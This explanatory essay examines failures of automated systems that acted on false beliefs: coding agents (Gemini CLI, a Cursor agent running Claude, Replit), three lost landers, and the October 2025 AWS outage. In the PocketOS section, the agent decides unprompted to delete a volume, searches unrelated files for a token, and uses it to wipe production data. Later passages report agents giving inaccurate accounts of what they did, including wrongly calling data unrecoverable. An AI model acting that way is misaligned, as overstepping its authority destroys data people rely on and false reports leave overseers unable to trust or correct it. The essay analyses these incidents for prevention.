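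| `move notes.txt ..\archive` | The notes become a file called `archive` | Notes, budget, photo |
| `move budget.xlsx ..\archive` | The budget takes that name and overwrites the notes | Budget, photo |
| `move photo.jpg ..\archive` | The photo takes that name and overwrites the budget | Photo |

The agent believes it has a folder with three files, but it actually has one file called "archive", which contains the photo. With 100 files, 99 would be lost. According to WinBuzzer, this is how Gupta lost everything except the last file the agent moved.

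### Checking that a command worked

In a read-after-write check, an agent runs a command and then reads the state back to confirm that the intended change happened. According to WinBuzzer, Gupta attributes the loss to the lack of such a check after the command to create the folder. Listing the parent folder at that point would have shown that the new folder was missing, before any files were moved.

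In the example, a check after the first move would also have been in time to save the notes, which still exist under the name "archive" until the second move. But the agent would have to check that "archive" is a folder. If it only checked that "archive" existed, the check would pass, because the notes now have that name.

Gemini did run a check, but on the wrong folder. Vanlightly's post *Remediation*, based partly on reading the transcript, reports that the agent listed the source folder, saw no files and declared that stage of the work complete. But the source folder would have been empty whether the move had succeeded or failed as it did. Listing the destination folder could have shown which had happened.

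The empty listing also suggests that the agent was moving files out of the source folder. If the new folder had been meant to go inside the source folder, the surviving file would have appeared in the listing under the new folder's name. The agent later wrote that security constraints prevented it from searching outside the project folder. If that was true, it could move files to a place it couldn't inspect, and it should have asked Gupta to confirm that the new folder was there.

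When Gupta couldn't find the folder, he asked the agent to undo what it had done. It tried and failed to restore the files from the folder, which had never existed. Vanlightly doubts that an agent in this position should attempt a repair, since its plan starts from the same false belief that caused the damage. He recommends recovery methods that don't depend on what the agent believes, such as backups, stored earlier versions and a log written before each operation.

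A commenter called gpm described a successful recovery in a discussion of the incident on the forum Hacker News, reproduced by a site called frontpage. Claude deleted a source file by mistake, noticed, and restored it with a version-control command. gpm said it was the wrong command for the job, but it worked because Claude had instructions to save a version after every command and had just done so.

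#### What remains inferred

This account of events comes from Gupta. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* links to his bug report and to what it calls a purported record of the full session. His explanation of how the files disappeared is less certain than the fact that they did. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion quotes Gupta's warning that he knows almost nothing about how the Windows command line works and that he analysed the incident with the help of AI.

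The `move` command does rename files in the way he describes. However, Windows normally prompts for confirmation before overwriting an existing file when someone types the command by hand, and skips the prompt when a batch script runs it. The explanation therefore also requires that Gemini CLI ran the commands in a way that suppressed the prompt.

These accounts also don't explain why the agent failed to create the folder, or what output it received when it tried. Gemini wrote afterwards that the command "likely failed silently", which is itself a guess. The model may have ignored an error message, or it may never have received one, in which case the fault lay at least partly in the harness or the command. A hidden failure is plausible. gpm reports having seen coding tools that didn't tell the model whether a terminal command had failed, and *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* found that agents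 seldom ignore an error they are shown.

### The deletion of PocketOS's database

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the live one that its customers relied on. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence:

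1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that some credentials didn't match.
2. It decided, without being asked, to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway.
3. It looked for an access token, which authorises requests much as a password does, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
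4. It used the token to send Railway a single deletion request, which identified the volume only by an ID.
5. Railway deleted the volume, which held the production database. This took nine seconds.

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Crane writes that he did not know it could also delete production data, and that Railway did not warn him when he created it. Railway's API had no confirmation step, such as typing the volume's name. Users had 48 hours to undo the same deletion if they made it in the dashboard, but deletions made through the API took effect immediately.

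Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, so deleting the volume also deleted them. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

The data turned out to be recoverable. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the company also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has configured backups. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. In *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, Leib (2026) quotes Crane as saying that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive getting involved.

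Crane had good reason to think that three months of data were gone. According to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and more than 30 hours after the deletion the company still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. But a backup missing from a dashboard may still exist elsewhere, and only Railway could check.

#### Where the accounts differ

The reports disagree about what the agent was doing. Crane mentions only a routine task in staging and says nobody asked for a deletion. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the agent was carrying out "infrastructure optimisation" and misinterpreted a command to "clean up unused resources". Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, writes that PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure rather than only in a test environment.

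Business Today's version implies that someone asked the agent to delete things and it chose the wrong ones, but according to Crane, the agent decided to delete things on its own. Business Today attributes its version to Crane, but his post mentions neither the optimisation task nor the clean-up command. The article also says the agent admitted to not verifying an "environment" tag, but the admission it prints doesn't include that. Jacobs may simply be describing the result, since the token did give the agent access to live systems. The written account in ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, for which Crane showed the session log on camera, agrees with his post.

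Crane and Railway also disagree about whether a token's access could be limited. Crane writes that every Railway token has full access to everything. Abdelwahab responds that tokens could be limited to one workspace or to one project and environment, and that PocketOS's token had the broadest scope available. He concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access.

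Both may be partly right. Abdelwahab lists tokens that are limited in where they work, but he mentions none limited to one kind of operation, apart from a separate system for third-party apps. A token limited to staging could not have been used for this deletion. But PocketOS needed the token to manage web domains, presumably including those of its live service, and a token limited to the production environment might still have been able to delete the production volume.

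Railway recovered the data, which contradicts Jacobs's statement that there was no independent backup tier. None of the accounts explains how an agent working in staging got the ID of a production volume.

### Checking what a deletion will affect

The PocketOS agent needed to check the scope of the deletion before sending the request. A read-after-write check would not have helped, because the agent would have found the volume gone, as intended, and the check would have passed.

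The agent had to find out which environment the volume belonged to and which service was using it. Checking that the volume existed would not have been enough, because the production volume did exist. The deletion request contained only an ID, so neither the agent nor anyone reading the request could tell from it whether the volume was for testing or live use. The agent could presumably have used the same token to look up these details without changing anything, and one extra request is very little work compared with the harm of losing a company's data.

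The agent could also have tested what the token allowed by using it to list the services it could reach. If the agent believed that its access was limited to staging, a production service in that list would have proved it wrong. It could have learned from Railway's documentation that deleting the volume would also delete its backups. That would have been a good reason to ask Crane first, even if the volume had been for testing.

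A scope check can also fail if it examines the agent's intention instead of the command it will run. In *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, a Cursor user reports that an agent moved a folder correctly and tried to delete the empty original, but a quoting error made the command delete the whole drive. *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows* describes a similar error, in a version of Cursor built in June 2026, that started deleting from the top level of another drive. If these users' reports are accurate, the agents had picked the right folders, so inspecting those folders would not have revealed the problem. The agents would have had to check the path Windows would receive once the quotation marks were processed.

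### What an agent's explanation is worth

Both agents confessed in dramatic terms. Gemini wrote that it had failed Gupta "completely and catastrophically" and cited its own "gross incompetence". Crane asked the Cursor agent why it had deleted the volume, and presents its reply as the agent "on the record, in writing". The agent said it had guessed that the deletion "would be scoped to staging only", had not verified this, and had violated every principle it had been given.

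This kind of explanation is new text that the model generates afterward in response to a question. If its earlier commands and their results are still in its context, the model might in principle recover some of what led to the original choice, but an accurate explanation can look the same as an invented one.

Commenters in the Hacker News discussion of the Gemini incident disagreed about whether it is worth asking a model why it did something. The commenter chowells argued that a model can only role-play how a human might answer. Another, nullc, suggested giving a model a false history in which it appears to have done something odd, then asking it why. According to nullc, the model will supply a reason even though it never made the decision. In reply to chowells, gpm argued that the question is still useful because the model can read a long transcript faster than a person can, and may spot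 that a tool hid an error or cut off its output. Used this way, the answer is a quick summary of the transcript, and a person still has to check it.

Some of the Cursor agent's statements can be checked this way. The session log can show whether it looked up the volume before deleting it and whether Crane had asked for a deletion. The log cannot confirm that the agent "guessed" the deletion would stay within staging unless the agent wrote down that assumption before it acted. The usual description, that the agent thought it was deleting test data, therefore rests largely on the confession. That description is plausible because the agent was trying to solve a problem in staging, but it may have sent the request without considering the environment.

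The confession's opening, "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!", restates a rule that, according to ServiceNow, was in the project rules Crane had written for the agent. When asked to account for a disaster, a model with that rule in its context is likely to generate an explanation that it guessed, whatever caused the deletion. The confession also overstates the case against the agent in one respect. The only other rule it quotes prohibits destructive commands in git, a version-control program, but the agent deleted the volume by other means. According to ServiceNow, the project rules also directly banned any destructive commands that the user hadn't requested.

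Gemini's confession that the move commands had sent the files to an unknown location was probably wrong. It implied that someone could still find the files, but if Gupta's analysis is right, the agent had overwritten all but one. The opposite error, reporting recoverable data as lost, can be just as harmful. In another incident in July 2025, which Vanlightly recounts, an agent from the company Replit deleted entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's production database and told him that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and got his data back.

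ServiceNow asked Crane whether the confession came from the session that deleted the volume or from a new one, but its article refers readers to a video for his answer. The model could have checked its own commands in the original session, but in a new one it would have known only what Crane told it or let it read. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises readers to be skeptical of the details because some of them come from the chatbot.

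Replaying the session would be a better way to find the cause. An investigator could restore the agent's context to just before the deletion, disconnect the agent from the real systems, and run it many times with the volume labelled as production and many times without the label. If the agent deleted the volume much less often when it could see the label, that would be evidence that missing information about the environment contributed to the deletion. If it deleted the volume equally often either way, a lookup alone would not have prevented the loss.

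### Model or infrastructure?

ServiceNow blames the architecture, not the model, arguing that the model understood the rules and could state exactly what it had done wrong. This conclusion suits ServiceNow's business, which sells software for controlling AI agents. The argument is also weak, because stating a rule after breaking it doesn't show that the model applied the rule when it acted.

The infrastructure can be faulted without that argument, because Railway's interface would have carried out the same request from anyone with the token, including an engineer who had pasted the wrong ID. Abdelwahab acknowledges that the interface treated the agent's request like one from an automated deployment script. After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions requested by software. PocketOS was also partly responsible, because it left a powerful token in a file that the agent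 could read, although Crane disputes that he could have known how powerful the token was.

The case against the model is that it did more than run commands someone had written, as a deployment script would. When it met an obstacle, it chose a destructive solution that nobody had requested, searched unrelated files for a token, and used one that PocketOS had created for another purpose. In a statement to Leib, Railway's chief executive called it a "rogue customer AI", though he also mentioned the token's full permissions and the missing delay.

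Crane blames the incident on Cursor, Railway and the backup design, and leaves the model's own responsibility for a later post. He points out that he was using an expensive flagship model with explicit safety rules, so a vendor could not easily say he should have bought a better one. Cursor's documentation advertised guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production environments, but they did not stop this one. By the time Railway restored the data, Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic (*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026).

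Any one of several changes could have prevented the loss: a lookup by the agent, a token without access to production, a delay before deletion, or recent backups that Crane could reach himself. Naming either the model or the infrastructure as the sole cause is therefore misleading. Limits enforced outside the model work whatever the agent believes, but they don't correct the belief. A 48-hour delay also protects the data only if someone notices the deletion within that time. People would probably notice within minutes if a live booking system lost its data, but they might not notice in time if the data came from an archive they open twice a year.

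## Three landers that misjudged their altitude or touchdown

Most of what is known about the PocketOS agent's reasons comes from its own confession. Engineers who investigate a spacecraft accident often have better evidence, because they can read the flight software, run it again, and compare the results with test records and any data the craft transmitted. The investigations of Mars Polar Lander (1999), Schiaparelli (2016) and Hakuto-R Mission 1 (2023) trace in detail how software came to act on a false altitude or a false touchdown.

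These landers ran conventional software that followed fixed rules, not language models, but each had to act on an estimate of its own state without human intervention. Mars Polar Lander's descent was due to last about five and a half minutes, less time than a radio signal takes to travel from Mars to Earth and back.

### Mars Polar Lander

On 3 December 1999, Mars Polar Lander turned to enter the Martian atmosphere, which pointed its antenna away from Earth as planned. It was due to resume transmitting 24 minutes after landing, but no signal came. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, appointed a Special Review Board to investigate. The board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) concludes that a false touchdown signal most probably caused the engines to shut down 40 metres above the ground.

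Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect the ground. The sensor sat beside a magnet, and when the foot moved, the field at the sensor weakened and triggered a signal. The legs unfolded while the lander was hanging from its parachute. In ground tests, unfolding them also briefly triggered the sensors, presumably because the jolt moved the feet.

The software had a safeguard against momentary signals, since it counted a touchdown only if two consecutive readings showed one. But most of the false signals in the tests lasted long enough to pass. The board considered it almost certain that at least one of the three legs would have produced such a signal on Mars. The rest would have followed automatically:

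1. A leg unfolds and its sensor reports contact for two readings in a row.
2. The software stores a touchdown. It doesn't act on this yet, because its touchdown check starts only at an altitude of 40 metres.
3. The leg settles and the sensor stops reporting contact, but the stored touchdown remains.
4. At 40 metres, the radar switches off and the touchdown check starts. The software finds the stored touchdown and shuts down the engines.

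The lander would have been descending at about 13 metres a second at that point. With Martian gravity at 3.7 m/s², it would have hit the ground at

$$\sqrt{13^2 + 2 \times 3.7 \times 40} \approx 22 \text{ metres a second},$$

about nine times the planned 2.4.

The designers meant the software to ignore any touchdown signal above 40 metres. It didn't act on those signals, but it stored them. According to Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, engineers knew about the false signals and required the software to ignore them, but the written requirement didn't describe them specifically, so the programmers didn't allow for them properly. Clearing the stored value at 40 metres and reading the sensors again would have prevented the error, because the legs had long stopped moving by then.

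The software could also have checked the touchdown signal against the altitude. The lander would have taken about three seconds to descend the last 40 metres even if it had not slowed any further, so a touchdown signal at 40 metres had to be false.

#### Missed warnings

After losing another Mars spacecraft in September 1999, JPL had more than 50 senior engineers look for ways the landing could fail. One they listed was a premature touchdown signal. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, described how the software worked and how it had been tested, and the engineers had no concerns. They were relying on that description, but the software behaved differently.

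A test could also have caught the error. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2001) notes that neither the software requirements nor the test plans called for checking that the software could withstand brief false signals, and that engineers didn't repeat the full leg-deployment test after correcting the wiring.

#### The most probable cause, not a proven one

The project had left out transmission during the descent to save money, so no flight data can confirm what happened. The board examined 33 possible failures and rated seven as plausible, including a loss of control and a landing on ground too steep or rough to survive. It found the evidence for the engine shutdown compelling but couldn't rule out the others.

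The software would almost certainly have destroyed the lander if the lander got as far as starting its engines. The Mars Program Independent Assessment Team (2000), which reviewed the whole Mars programme for NASA, points out that nobody knows whether the lander got that far.

For the next lander, the JPL board recommended correcting the false touchdown indication, reviewing the other signals that trigger landing steps, and transmitting data during descent. More generally, it recommended testing a craft in the configuration in which it will fly and deliberately feeding its software faults. A test that unfolded the legs with the sensors correctly wired and then ran the software through the descent to 40 metres would have revealed the stored false touchdown indication.

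### Schiaparelli

The European Space Agency (ESA) built Schiaparelli to practise landing on Mars. It transmitted throughout its descent on 19 October 2016, so the investigators had much more evidence. *EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the public version of the inquiry's report, traces the crash to about a second of bad data from a sensor that was working as designed.

The sensor, an inertial measurement unit, measures how fast a craft is turning. It doesn't measure which way the craft is pointing, known as its attitude. The software has to work that out by starting from a known attitude $\theta_0$ and adding up all the turning since:

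$$\theta(t) = \theta_0 + \int_0^t \omega \, ds$$

Here $\omega$ is the measured rate of turning. Even a brief error in $\omega$ leaves $\theta$ wrong until something else corrects it.

Schiaparelli's parachute opened normally at an altitude of 12 km and a speed of 1,730 km/h, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016). The craft then swung faster than its sensor could measure, and the sensor flagged that it had reached its limit. While the flag was up, the software calculated as if the craft were turning steadily at that limit, when it was actually swinging back and forth.

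Engineers expected the flag to stay up for 15 milliseconds, but it lasted far longer. If the limit was 180 degrees a second, the software would have added less than 3 degrees of false rotation in 15 milliseconds, but over 160 in nine-tenths of a second. The actual error was about 165 degrees. The swinging soon died down and the sensor's readings were good again, but the software now calculated that the craft was almost upside down.

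#### From a wrong angle to a negative altitude

The error did no harm until the radar came on, nearly a minute later. The radar measured the distance to the ground along the craft's own axis, and the software used the attitude to convert this into a height. In simplified form, for a measured distance $r$,

$$h = r \cos\theta.$$

If the craft hangs straight down, $\cos\theta$ is 1 and the height equals the distance. At 165 degrees, the cosine is −0.97, so a correctly measured distance of 5 km gives a calculated height of −4.8 km.

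The software compared the radar's results with those from the inertial unit and detected a disagreement that lasted more than five seconds. But its designers had planned for only one cause, a radar fault. Since the craft couldn't land without radar, they had the software use the radar data anyway once the time limit passed. It had no rule for a wrong attitude, and it went on combining the radar's accurate distance with the wrong angle.

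It released the parachute because the calculated altitude was below the limit for doing so. Then the thrusters fired, and switched off as soon as the rules allowed. They were meant to stop when the craft's energy fell below a set level. Per kilogram, that energy is roughly

$$e = gh + \tfrac{1}{2}v^2.$$

At a true altitude of 3.7 km, the software's value for $h$ would have been about −3,600 metres. If the craft was falling at 70 metres a second, its speed contributed about 2,450 joules per kilogram and the false altitude about −13,300, for a total far below any sensible threshold.

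The thrusters therefore ran for 3 seconds instead of 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, and Schiaparelli switched on its systems for use on the ground while it was still falling. It hit Mars about 34 seconds later at roughly 540 km/h.

#### The checks the inquiry recommended

Tolker-Nielsen lists several sanity checks for future landers. The software should check the attitude itself and reject a negative altitude, a downward acceleration greater than gravity, or a fall from 3.7 km to below zero within a second. It should also compare the measurements with the timeline worked out before the flight.

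The software could have detected that its attitude estimate was wrong before it calculated an altitude. The radar was receiving echoes from the surface, which it couldn't have done while pointing at the sky. The accelerometers also registered the craft's rotation, because the inertial unit sat away from the centre of gravity. After the crash, investigators used the accelerometer data to confirm that the rotation readings were sound, although software would have had to do this within seconds.

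A falling craft can't stop and wait for instructions when it detects an error, so the inquiry also called for backup modes that could attempt a landing with degraded information. It thought the radar could have supplied the craft's tilt, and that a landing might still have been possible after the attitude went wrong.

According to the report, Schiaparelli would probably have landed safely if the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds. The missing checks would then probably never have been discovered.

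### Hakuto-R Mission 1

The private Japanese company ispace built the Hakuto-R Mission 1 Moon lander and investigated its loss. On 26 April 2023, the lander completed its planned braking and slowed to less than 1 metre a second, but it was still about 5 km above the surface (ispace, 2023).

The lander's software kept a running estimate of its altitude from an inertial unit, and a laser rangefinder measured the distance to the ground. SpaceNews reports that the two figures had come to agree earlier in the descent.

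The lander then crossed the rim of a crater, and the ground beneath it dropped away. According to jatan.space's *Moon Monday #129*, the rangefinder correctly measured an altitude increase of about 3 km, but a software filter rejected the reading because it differed too much from the estimate. SpacePolicyOnline's *Japanese Lunar Lander Hakuto-R M1 Failed Due to Software Error* quotes ispace's explanation that the software treated the sensor as faulty and ignored its altitude data from then on.

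Using only the estimate, the software calculated that the lander had reached the surface. The lander kept descending very slowly until its fuel ran out, and then fell. Descending the remaining 5 km at 1 metre a second would have taken 83 minutes.

The published figures don't fully match, since a 3 km jump doesn't by itself produce a 5 km error. The inertial estimate may have drifted once the rangefinder stopped correcting it.

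#### A filter with a good purpose

The filter was a reasonable precaution, meant to keep the lander stable if the rangefinder failed. If a faulty sensor had reported an extra 3 km of altitude, a lander that relied on it might have braked too late and hit the ground at speed. Underestimating the altitude is also fatal to a lander, though it takes longer, because the craft slows down too early and uses up its fuel hovering.

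The filter also prevented the software from discovering its mistake. Suppose it rejects any reading $z$ that differs from the estimate $\hat{h}$ by more than a limit $\tau$:

$$|z - \hat{h}| > \tau$$

Suppose the software estimates the lander's altitude at 2 km, the rangefinder reads 5 km, and the software rejects any reading that differs from its estimate by more than 1 km. It rejects this one and keeps its estimate. A minute later the lander has descended 60 metres, so the estimate is 1.94 km and the reading is 4.94 km. The gap is still 3 km, and the software rejects the reading again. The error persists because the software keeps rejecting the only readings that could correct it.

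According to Engadget's *Japan's ispace says Hakuto-R crashed because it got confused*, ispace's simulations of the landing had left out the terrain along the route. TechPlugged's *ispace* adds that a late change of landing site was a main factor. A limit that suits a flat approach can be wrong for one that crosses a crater wall, so ispace should have retested the filter after moving the site, by simulating the whole approach over the real terrain.

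### When should software disbelieve a sensor?

At the critical moment, each craft probably had evidence on board that contradicted its software:

| Lander | Software's conclusion | True state | Contradicting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Polar Lander (probable) | Touchdown | 40 metres up | The altitude that had just switched on the touchdown check |
| Schiaparelli | Below ground level | 3.7 km up | Radar echoes from the surface |
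| Hakuto-R Mission 1 | At the surface | 5 km up | Every rangefinder reading since the crater rim |

Mars Polar Lander's software accepted a momentary signal and kept it too long. Schiaparelli's software used a bad reading in every later calculation. A plausibility test, which rejects a reading that differs too much from what the software expects, could have exposed either error. But Hakuto-R's software had such a test, and the test caused the loss of the lander.

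Some of the checks that Tolker-Nielsen recommends after Schiaparelli could have repeated Hakuto-R's error. Under one rule, altitude can't change by kilometres within a second, but height above the ground can do that when a craft crosses a cliff. A sudden jump of 3 km is unlikely but possible, and how unlikely depends on where the craft is. Comparing measurements with a pre-flight timeline is risky in the same way if the timeline is wrong about the terrain. The rule against negative altitudes is much safer. A craft in flight can't be below the ground beneath it, so a negative value always means that something in the calculation is wrong.

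Even a sound test shows only that two values conflict, not which one is wrong. Schiaparelli and Hakuto-R had opposite rules for settling this in advance. Schiaparelli's software kept using the radar despite the conflict, while Hakuto-R's discarded the rangefinder's readings. In both cases, the instrument that measured the distance to the ground was right and the estimate from inertial data was wrong. But that doesn't make "trust the radar" a good general rule. The JPL board worried that Mars Polar Lander's radar might measure the distance to the craft's discarded heat shield instead of the ground.

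Twenty-three years earlier, the board had also found a fault in Mars Polar Lander that closely resembles Hakuto-R's. If the radar's speed measurements disagreed with the speed calculated from inertial data, the software could lock out the radar and try to land without it. The board thought this was unlikely to have happened in 1999, because the inertial unit would have had to perform far outside its specification, but still listed the fault among those to fix before the next landing.

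Hakuto-R's software could have set the rangefinder's readings aside temporarily. *Verified Tool Calls* lets its software verifier return "unknown" in cases like this, and a lander could likewise keep both altitudes as possibilities while it looks for evidence to decide between them. A broken sensor often gives scattered or frozen readings. Hakuto-R's rangefinder presumably showed a single jump and then a steady decrease that matched the lander's descent, as it would after a real drop in the ground. But a sensor with a constant error of 3 km would produce the same pattern, so consistency over time can't settle the matter alone, as Mars Polar Lander's two matching readings also showed.

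A map would have been better evidence because it is independent of both instruments. The crater was a known feature, and a map would have predicted a 3 km jump at its rim. Without a map, the software could still have detected the error when its altitude estimate reached zero but the legs had not touched the ground. That mismatch is a good reason for a lander to recheck the readings it rejected while it still has fuel.

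## How wrong health signals spread: the AWS outage of October 2025

Each of the three landers acted on its own false estimate, and only that lander was lost. In a data centre, programs act on one another's outputs, so a wrong signal about one component can take working ones out of service. This happened on 19 and 20 October 2025 in the Northern Virginia region of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power and storage to other companies. The programs responsible followed fixed rules and were not AI models.

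AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) gives the sequence, in Pacific time:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 PM, 19 October | The address record for the DynamoDB database becomes empty |
| 12:38 AM, 20 October | Engineers trace the fault to the address records |
| 2:25 AM | Engineers finish restoring the records, but a backlog blocks new virtual machines |
| 4:14 AM | Engineers limit incoming work and start restarting the overloaded managers |
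| 5:28 AM | New machines start again, but their network settings arrive late |
| 6:52 AM | Monitoring detects failing health checks |
| 9:36 AM | Engineers switch off automatic failover |
| 10:36 AM | Network settings arrive at normal speed again |
| 2:09 PM | Engineers switch automatic failover back on |

### A check that was out of date when it mattered

Many AWS customers and AWS's own services store data in DynamoDB. A program reaches DynamoDB by looking up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, which returns the numerical addresses of machines that can answer. AWS updates these records automatically because machines constantly join, fail or reach capacity.

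A program called the Planner monitors the load balancers, which distribute incoming requests, and regularly writes a new plan for how much traffic each should get. Other programs, called Enactors, copy the latest plan into the DNS, one endpoint (a named point of entry to the service) at a time. Three Enactors run independently in separate zones of the region, so updates can continue if one fails.

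Before an Enactor starts, it checks once that its plan is newer than the last one applied. AWS doesn't publish the plan numbers, but with invented ones the failure went like this:

1. Enactor A picks up plan 100. The last plan applied was 99, so the check passes.
2. Enactor A runs into unusual delays and has to retry several endpoints. Meanwhile the Planner writes plans 101 to 140.
3. Enactor B picks up plan 140 and quickly applies it to every endpoint.
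4. Enactor A reaches DynamoDB's main endpoint for the region and overwrites plan 140 with plan 100.
5. Enactor B cleans up by deleting plans much older than 140, including plan 100. All the addresses for that endpoint disappear.

Deleting the active plan also left the system in an inconsistent state that no Enactor could update, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

Enactor A checked the right quantity and got the right answer, but that answer was out of date by the time A used it. Checking again before updating each endpoint would have made the error less likely but still possible, because Enactor B could write between A's check and A's update. The comparison has to be part of the update itself, so that a plan can replace only an older one.

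The clean-up used a plan's age as a proxy for whether the plan was still in use, and old plans normally aren't. If it had checked whether any endpoint still used plan 100, it could have left the plan in place, and DynamoDB would have had an outdated list of addresses instead of an empty one. Many of those outdated addresses probably still worked.

AWS promises to fix the race between Enactors and add protections against incorrect plans, but it gives no details. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* lists questions that AWS's summary doesn't answer, including why one Enactor was so slow and whether this had happened before.

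### Silence is not proof of a crash

The empty record next affected EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines. An EC2 manager holds a lease on each physical server, which shows that the manager is in contact with the server and knows its state. To keep the lease, the manager has to check in with the server every few minutes. These checks depended on DynamoDB, so they began to fail at 11:48 PM, and leases expired over the next two and a half hours.

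The servers and the virtual machines already running on them were fine. But EC2 doesn't start new machines on a server without a lease, so after DynamoDB came back, customers who requested new machines received an "insufficient capacity" error. The hardware was there, but the managers no longer had leases for it. A customer who took the message literally might have waited for others to release machines, which would not have helped.

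A lease that expires is a kind of timeout, and a timeout can't distinguish a dead machine from a slow one. If a server usually replies within a second but hasn't replied when a 10-second timeout ends, it may have crashed or it may reply a second later. A longer timeout causes fewer false alarms but leaves dead servers in service for longer. In this case the replies were missing for another reason, a fault in a database that the check itself needed.

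Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, studied this problem in systems with no limit on how long a message or a step can take. Earlier work had proved that programs in such a system can't be guaranteed to agree on a decision if even one of them might crash. Chandra and Toueg trace this to the difficulty of telling whether a program has crashed or is only "very slow".

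Chandra and Toueg's "Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems" proposes accepting that failure detectors make mistakes and designing the rest of the system to survive them. A detector keeps a list of programs it suspects have crashed. If a suspect turns out to be alive, the detector takes it off the list and waits longer before suspecting it again. A wrong suspicion must not stop a live program from doing its work. With the paper's methods, a detector that keeps making mistakes may prevent a group of programs from ever reaching a decision, but it can't make them reach different ones. The paper contrasts this with Isis, an older system that forced wrongly suspected programs to crash.

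EC2's leases met part of this standard. A server that lost its lease kept its existing machines running, but it couldn't accept new ones.

### A backlog that outlasted its cause

When DynamoDB came back at 2:25 AM, the EC2 managers tried to renew the leases across the whole region. There were so many leases that attempts timed out before they finished, and each failure added another attempt to the queue.

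Suppose a manager can process 100 lease attempts a minute and each attempt expires after 5 minutes. If 400 servers are waiting, the last gets its lease after 4 minutes. If 10,000 are waiting, only the first 500 get leases before the remaining attempts expire. If the manager still processes expired attempts and queues a retry for each, it can stay fully busy while making almost no progress. It will also soon have to renew the 500 leases it granted.

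A *metastable failure* is an overload that persists after its trigger is gone, because the overload creates more work. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson and colleagues, 2021) introduced a framework for such failures, based on examples from large production systems. AWS uses the term "congestive collapse", but the lease backlog fits this definition. Restoring DynamoDB removed the trigger, but the EC2 managers took another three hours to recover.

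AWS had no established procedure for this situation. After trying several other measures, engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 AM and began restarting selected managers, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 AM every server had a lease again. Restarting the managers helped because the queues were the problem, but it would not have fixed the empty DNS record.

Bronson and colleagues described protection against unknown metastable failures as an open problem. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025), published a few months before the outage, proposes combining mathematical models of queues with simulations to predict when a service is vulnerable. AWS plans to add tests of the lease recovery and to limit incoming work, based on queue length, in the systems that send out network settings. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage*,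 the company also plans to use formal methods, which verify a design mathematically, even for systems such as DynamoDB's DNS automation.

### Machines that started but could not connect

A new virtual machine needs network settings before it can communicate. The system that sends these settings had a large backlog after the night's failures, and by 6:21 AM its delays were growing. New machines were starting, but customers couldn't reach them.

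The delays may explain why AWS's summary appears to contradict itself. It says at the start that launches failed until 10:36 AM, but later says they began to succeed at 5:28 AM. If a machine starts without a network connection, the program that started it counts the launch as a success even though it has failed for the customer.

*Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017), a paper by Microsoft researchers and engineers, calls this kind of disagreement a gray failure. At least one user of a system sees a problem that the system's own monitor does not detect. The paper's simplest example is a server whose request-handling part is stuck while the part that sends its heartbeat signal still works. The monitor receives the heartbeat and reports that the server is healthy, but no customer gets an answer.

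A monitor can also miss a fault when it reaches a machine by a different route than customers do. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, some virtual machines lost their external network connection because of faults such as a driver bug. Their heartbeats still arrived, because a program on the same physical server received them locally and forwarded them. Nothing tested the connection that customers used, so no repair began until a customer complained.

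A fault of this kind in one component can affect almost every request. Suppose a request needs answers from 50 servers, and each answer travels through one of 16 network switches chosen at random. If one switch silently drops some packets, the chance that the request involves that switch is

$$1 - \left(\frac{15}{16}\right)^{50} \approx 96\%.$$

Traffic moves to other switches automatically when a switch stops, but usually not when it merely loses some packets.

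### Health checks that removed working capacity

The late network settings also caused the opposite error, in which the monitor registered a failure although the machines were fine. AWS's Network Load Balancer sends requests to a customer's servers. A separate subsystem runs health checks, automatic tests used as a sign of whether a component is working, and removes components from service when they fail.

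That morning, the health check subsystem brought new machines into service before their network settings had fully arrived. These machines seem to have been running the checks, because AWS's summary describes the load balancer nodes and the servers behind them as healthy. The checks alternated between failing and passing, and each failure removed working capacity from DNS until a later check passed.

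The constant changes added load to the health check subsystem and slowed it down. The delayed checks then triggered automatic failover, which moves traffic away from an entire zone when it appears to be failing. Some customers' applications lost so much capacity that the remaining servers couldn't carry the traffic, and users got connection errors.

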